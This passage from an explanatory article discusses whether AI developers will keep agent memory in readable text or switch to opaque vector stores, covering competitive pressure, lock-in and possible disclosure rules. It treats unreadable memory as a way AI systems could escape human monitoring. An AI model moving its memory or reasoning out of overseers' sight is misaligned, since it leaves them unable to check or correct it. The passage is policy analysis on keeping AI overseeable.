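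If one developer keeps its memory in text and a rival gains an advantage by switching to vectors, customers may move to the rival, and overseers would still face an opaque system. Pachocki has warned against a race into unmonitorability, according to The Next Web.

How much business a company would lose by keeping memory in text depends on how much text hurts its agents' performance, and the published results suggest that text slows agents more than it worsens their results. Customers also have reasons to prefer text, since they can correct a line, delete it, or take the whole file to another company's model. Most latent stores work only with the model that wrote them, which could tempt vendors to use them, because a customer can't easily leave once an assistant has built up a year of unreadable memories.

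A rule that applied to all companies would remove much of the disadvantage. Companies would probably accept a disclosure requirement more easily than a required format, since they could comply without changing their products. Redwood Research concedes, however, that they would have to share some intellectual property. Disclosure could also backfire, because a company that learned its rivals had switched to vectors might feel more pressure to do the same.
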